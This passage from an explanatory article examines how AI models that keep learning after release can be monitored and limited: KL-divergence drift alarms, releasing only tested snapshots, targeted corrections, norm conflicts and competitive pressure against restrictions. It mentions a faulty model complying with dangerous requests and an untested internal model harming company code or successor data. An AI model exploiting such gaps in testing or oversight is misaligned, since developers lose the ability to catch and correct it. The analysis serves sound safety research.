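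A simpler warning sign is how far the model's outputs have moved overall, measured by KL divergence. In Paula and colleagues' experiments, Gemma's accuracy on its first task rose from 22% to 55%, but its divergence was already six times that of the other models. Two tasks later, its average accuracy had fallen to 32%. But Qwen ended with about the same divergence that Gemma had after its first task, and its accuracy was still 59%. Across all 18 checkpoints, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but the link was weak when the tasks came in reverse order (−0.29). Paula and colleagues therefore don't yet recommend a threshold for intervening.

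An alarm limits drift only if the developer responds, for example by restoring an earlier checkpoint.

### Releasing only tested snapshots

A company can let a model learn internally and release only the versions that pass its tests. Each evaluation then remains valid until the next update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes. However, users have to wait for what the model learns, about three weeks on average if releases are monthly and testing takes a week.

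This limits users' exposure to untested versions, but it doesn't limit the total drift if the developer trains each release from the last one. The developer could instead train every release from the original checkpoint on all the lessons accepted so far. Errors in one release would then not automatically carry over to the next, but each training run would be longer than the last.

The tests also protect only people outside the company. If the unreleased model writes the company's code or prepares data for its successors, it could do harm before anyone tests it.

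### When a model ought to change

Staying close to the tested state is desirable only if that state was good. Chen and colleagues point out that new regulations, changing norms and newly discovered faults may require targeted corrections, and that repeating the whole alignment process for each one is impractical. Learning after release could make such corrections faster, and feedback from use could strengthen good behaviour, as it did in the CLaaS experiments. LANCET, a method in Chen and colleagues' survey, traces bad behaviour to the training examples that caused it and makes a targeted correction.

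A penalty for moving away from the tested model limits repairs as much as damage. Suppose a fault makes the released model comply with a dangerous request 98% of the time, and the developer adds a one-point reward for refusing. With the same penalty as before, the model would still comply about 95% of the time. The developer would need a stronger reward or a weaker penalty, and could then test the corrected model before making it the new reference.

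Developers also have to decide which preferences should take priority. Chen and colleagues distinguish between a model forgetting an old norm and a conflict between two norms that both apply. For example, a hospital might want its assistant to answer frankly about lethal doses, while an assistant for the general public should be more careful. Most current methods address only forgetting, and preserving every earlier preference equally would not resolve such conflicts. The survey found no dedicated benchmark for them.

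### Would less restricted learners win?

The main objection to these restrictions is that a developer that limits its model could lose customers to one whose model learns faster or better. The gap between 60.0% and 73.5% in mathematics shows how much one restriction can reduce performance. Too much protection can also defeat the purpose of learning. In Li and colleagues' tests, a method called L2P avoided forgetting by storing what it learned in separate prompts, but its final score was 34.0, below the 39.7 for training with no protection.

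But unrestricted learning isn't always better, because forgetting also hurts performance. LifeAlign ended with much better results than unprotected training, and filtering examples by gradient either improved task scores or left them almost unchanged. These experiments covered only four to six tasks, and the same restrictions might hurt performance over hundreds.

Bounded learning may also be enough for most work. An accounting assistant needs to learn a firm's clients, file formats and preferences, most of which could fit in notes or a small adapter. It probably doesn't need to change how it reasons or what it will refuse to do. Once companies have built software to read, share and edit these notes, a less transparent method would have to be clearly better to replace them.

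The reply is weaker for long research projects, where the model may need to build new concepts on top of one another. Unrestricted learners might then be confined to a few laboratories, which would leave fewer models to watch. They would also be some of the most capable models, and would benefit most from each further loosening of the limits. Nobody has yet run restricted and unrestricted learners on the same job for months, so the size of the unrestricted learners' advantage is unknown.
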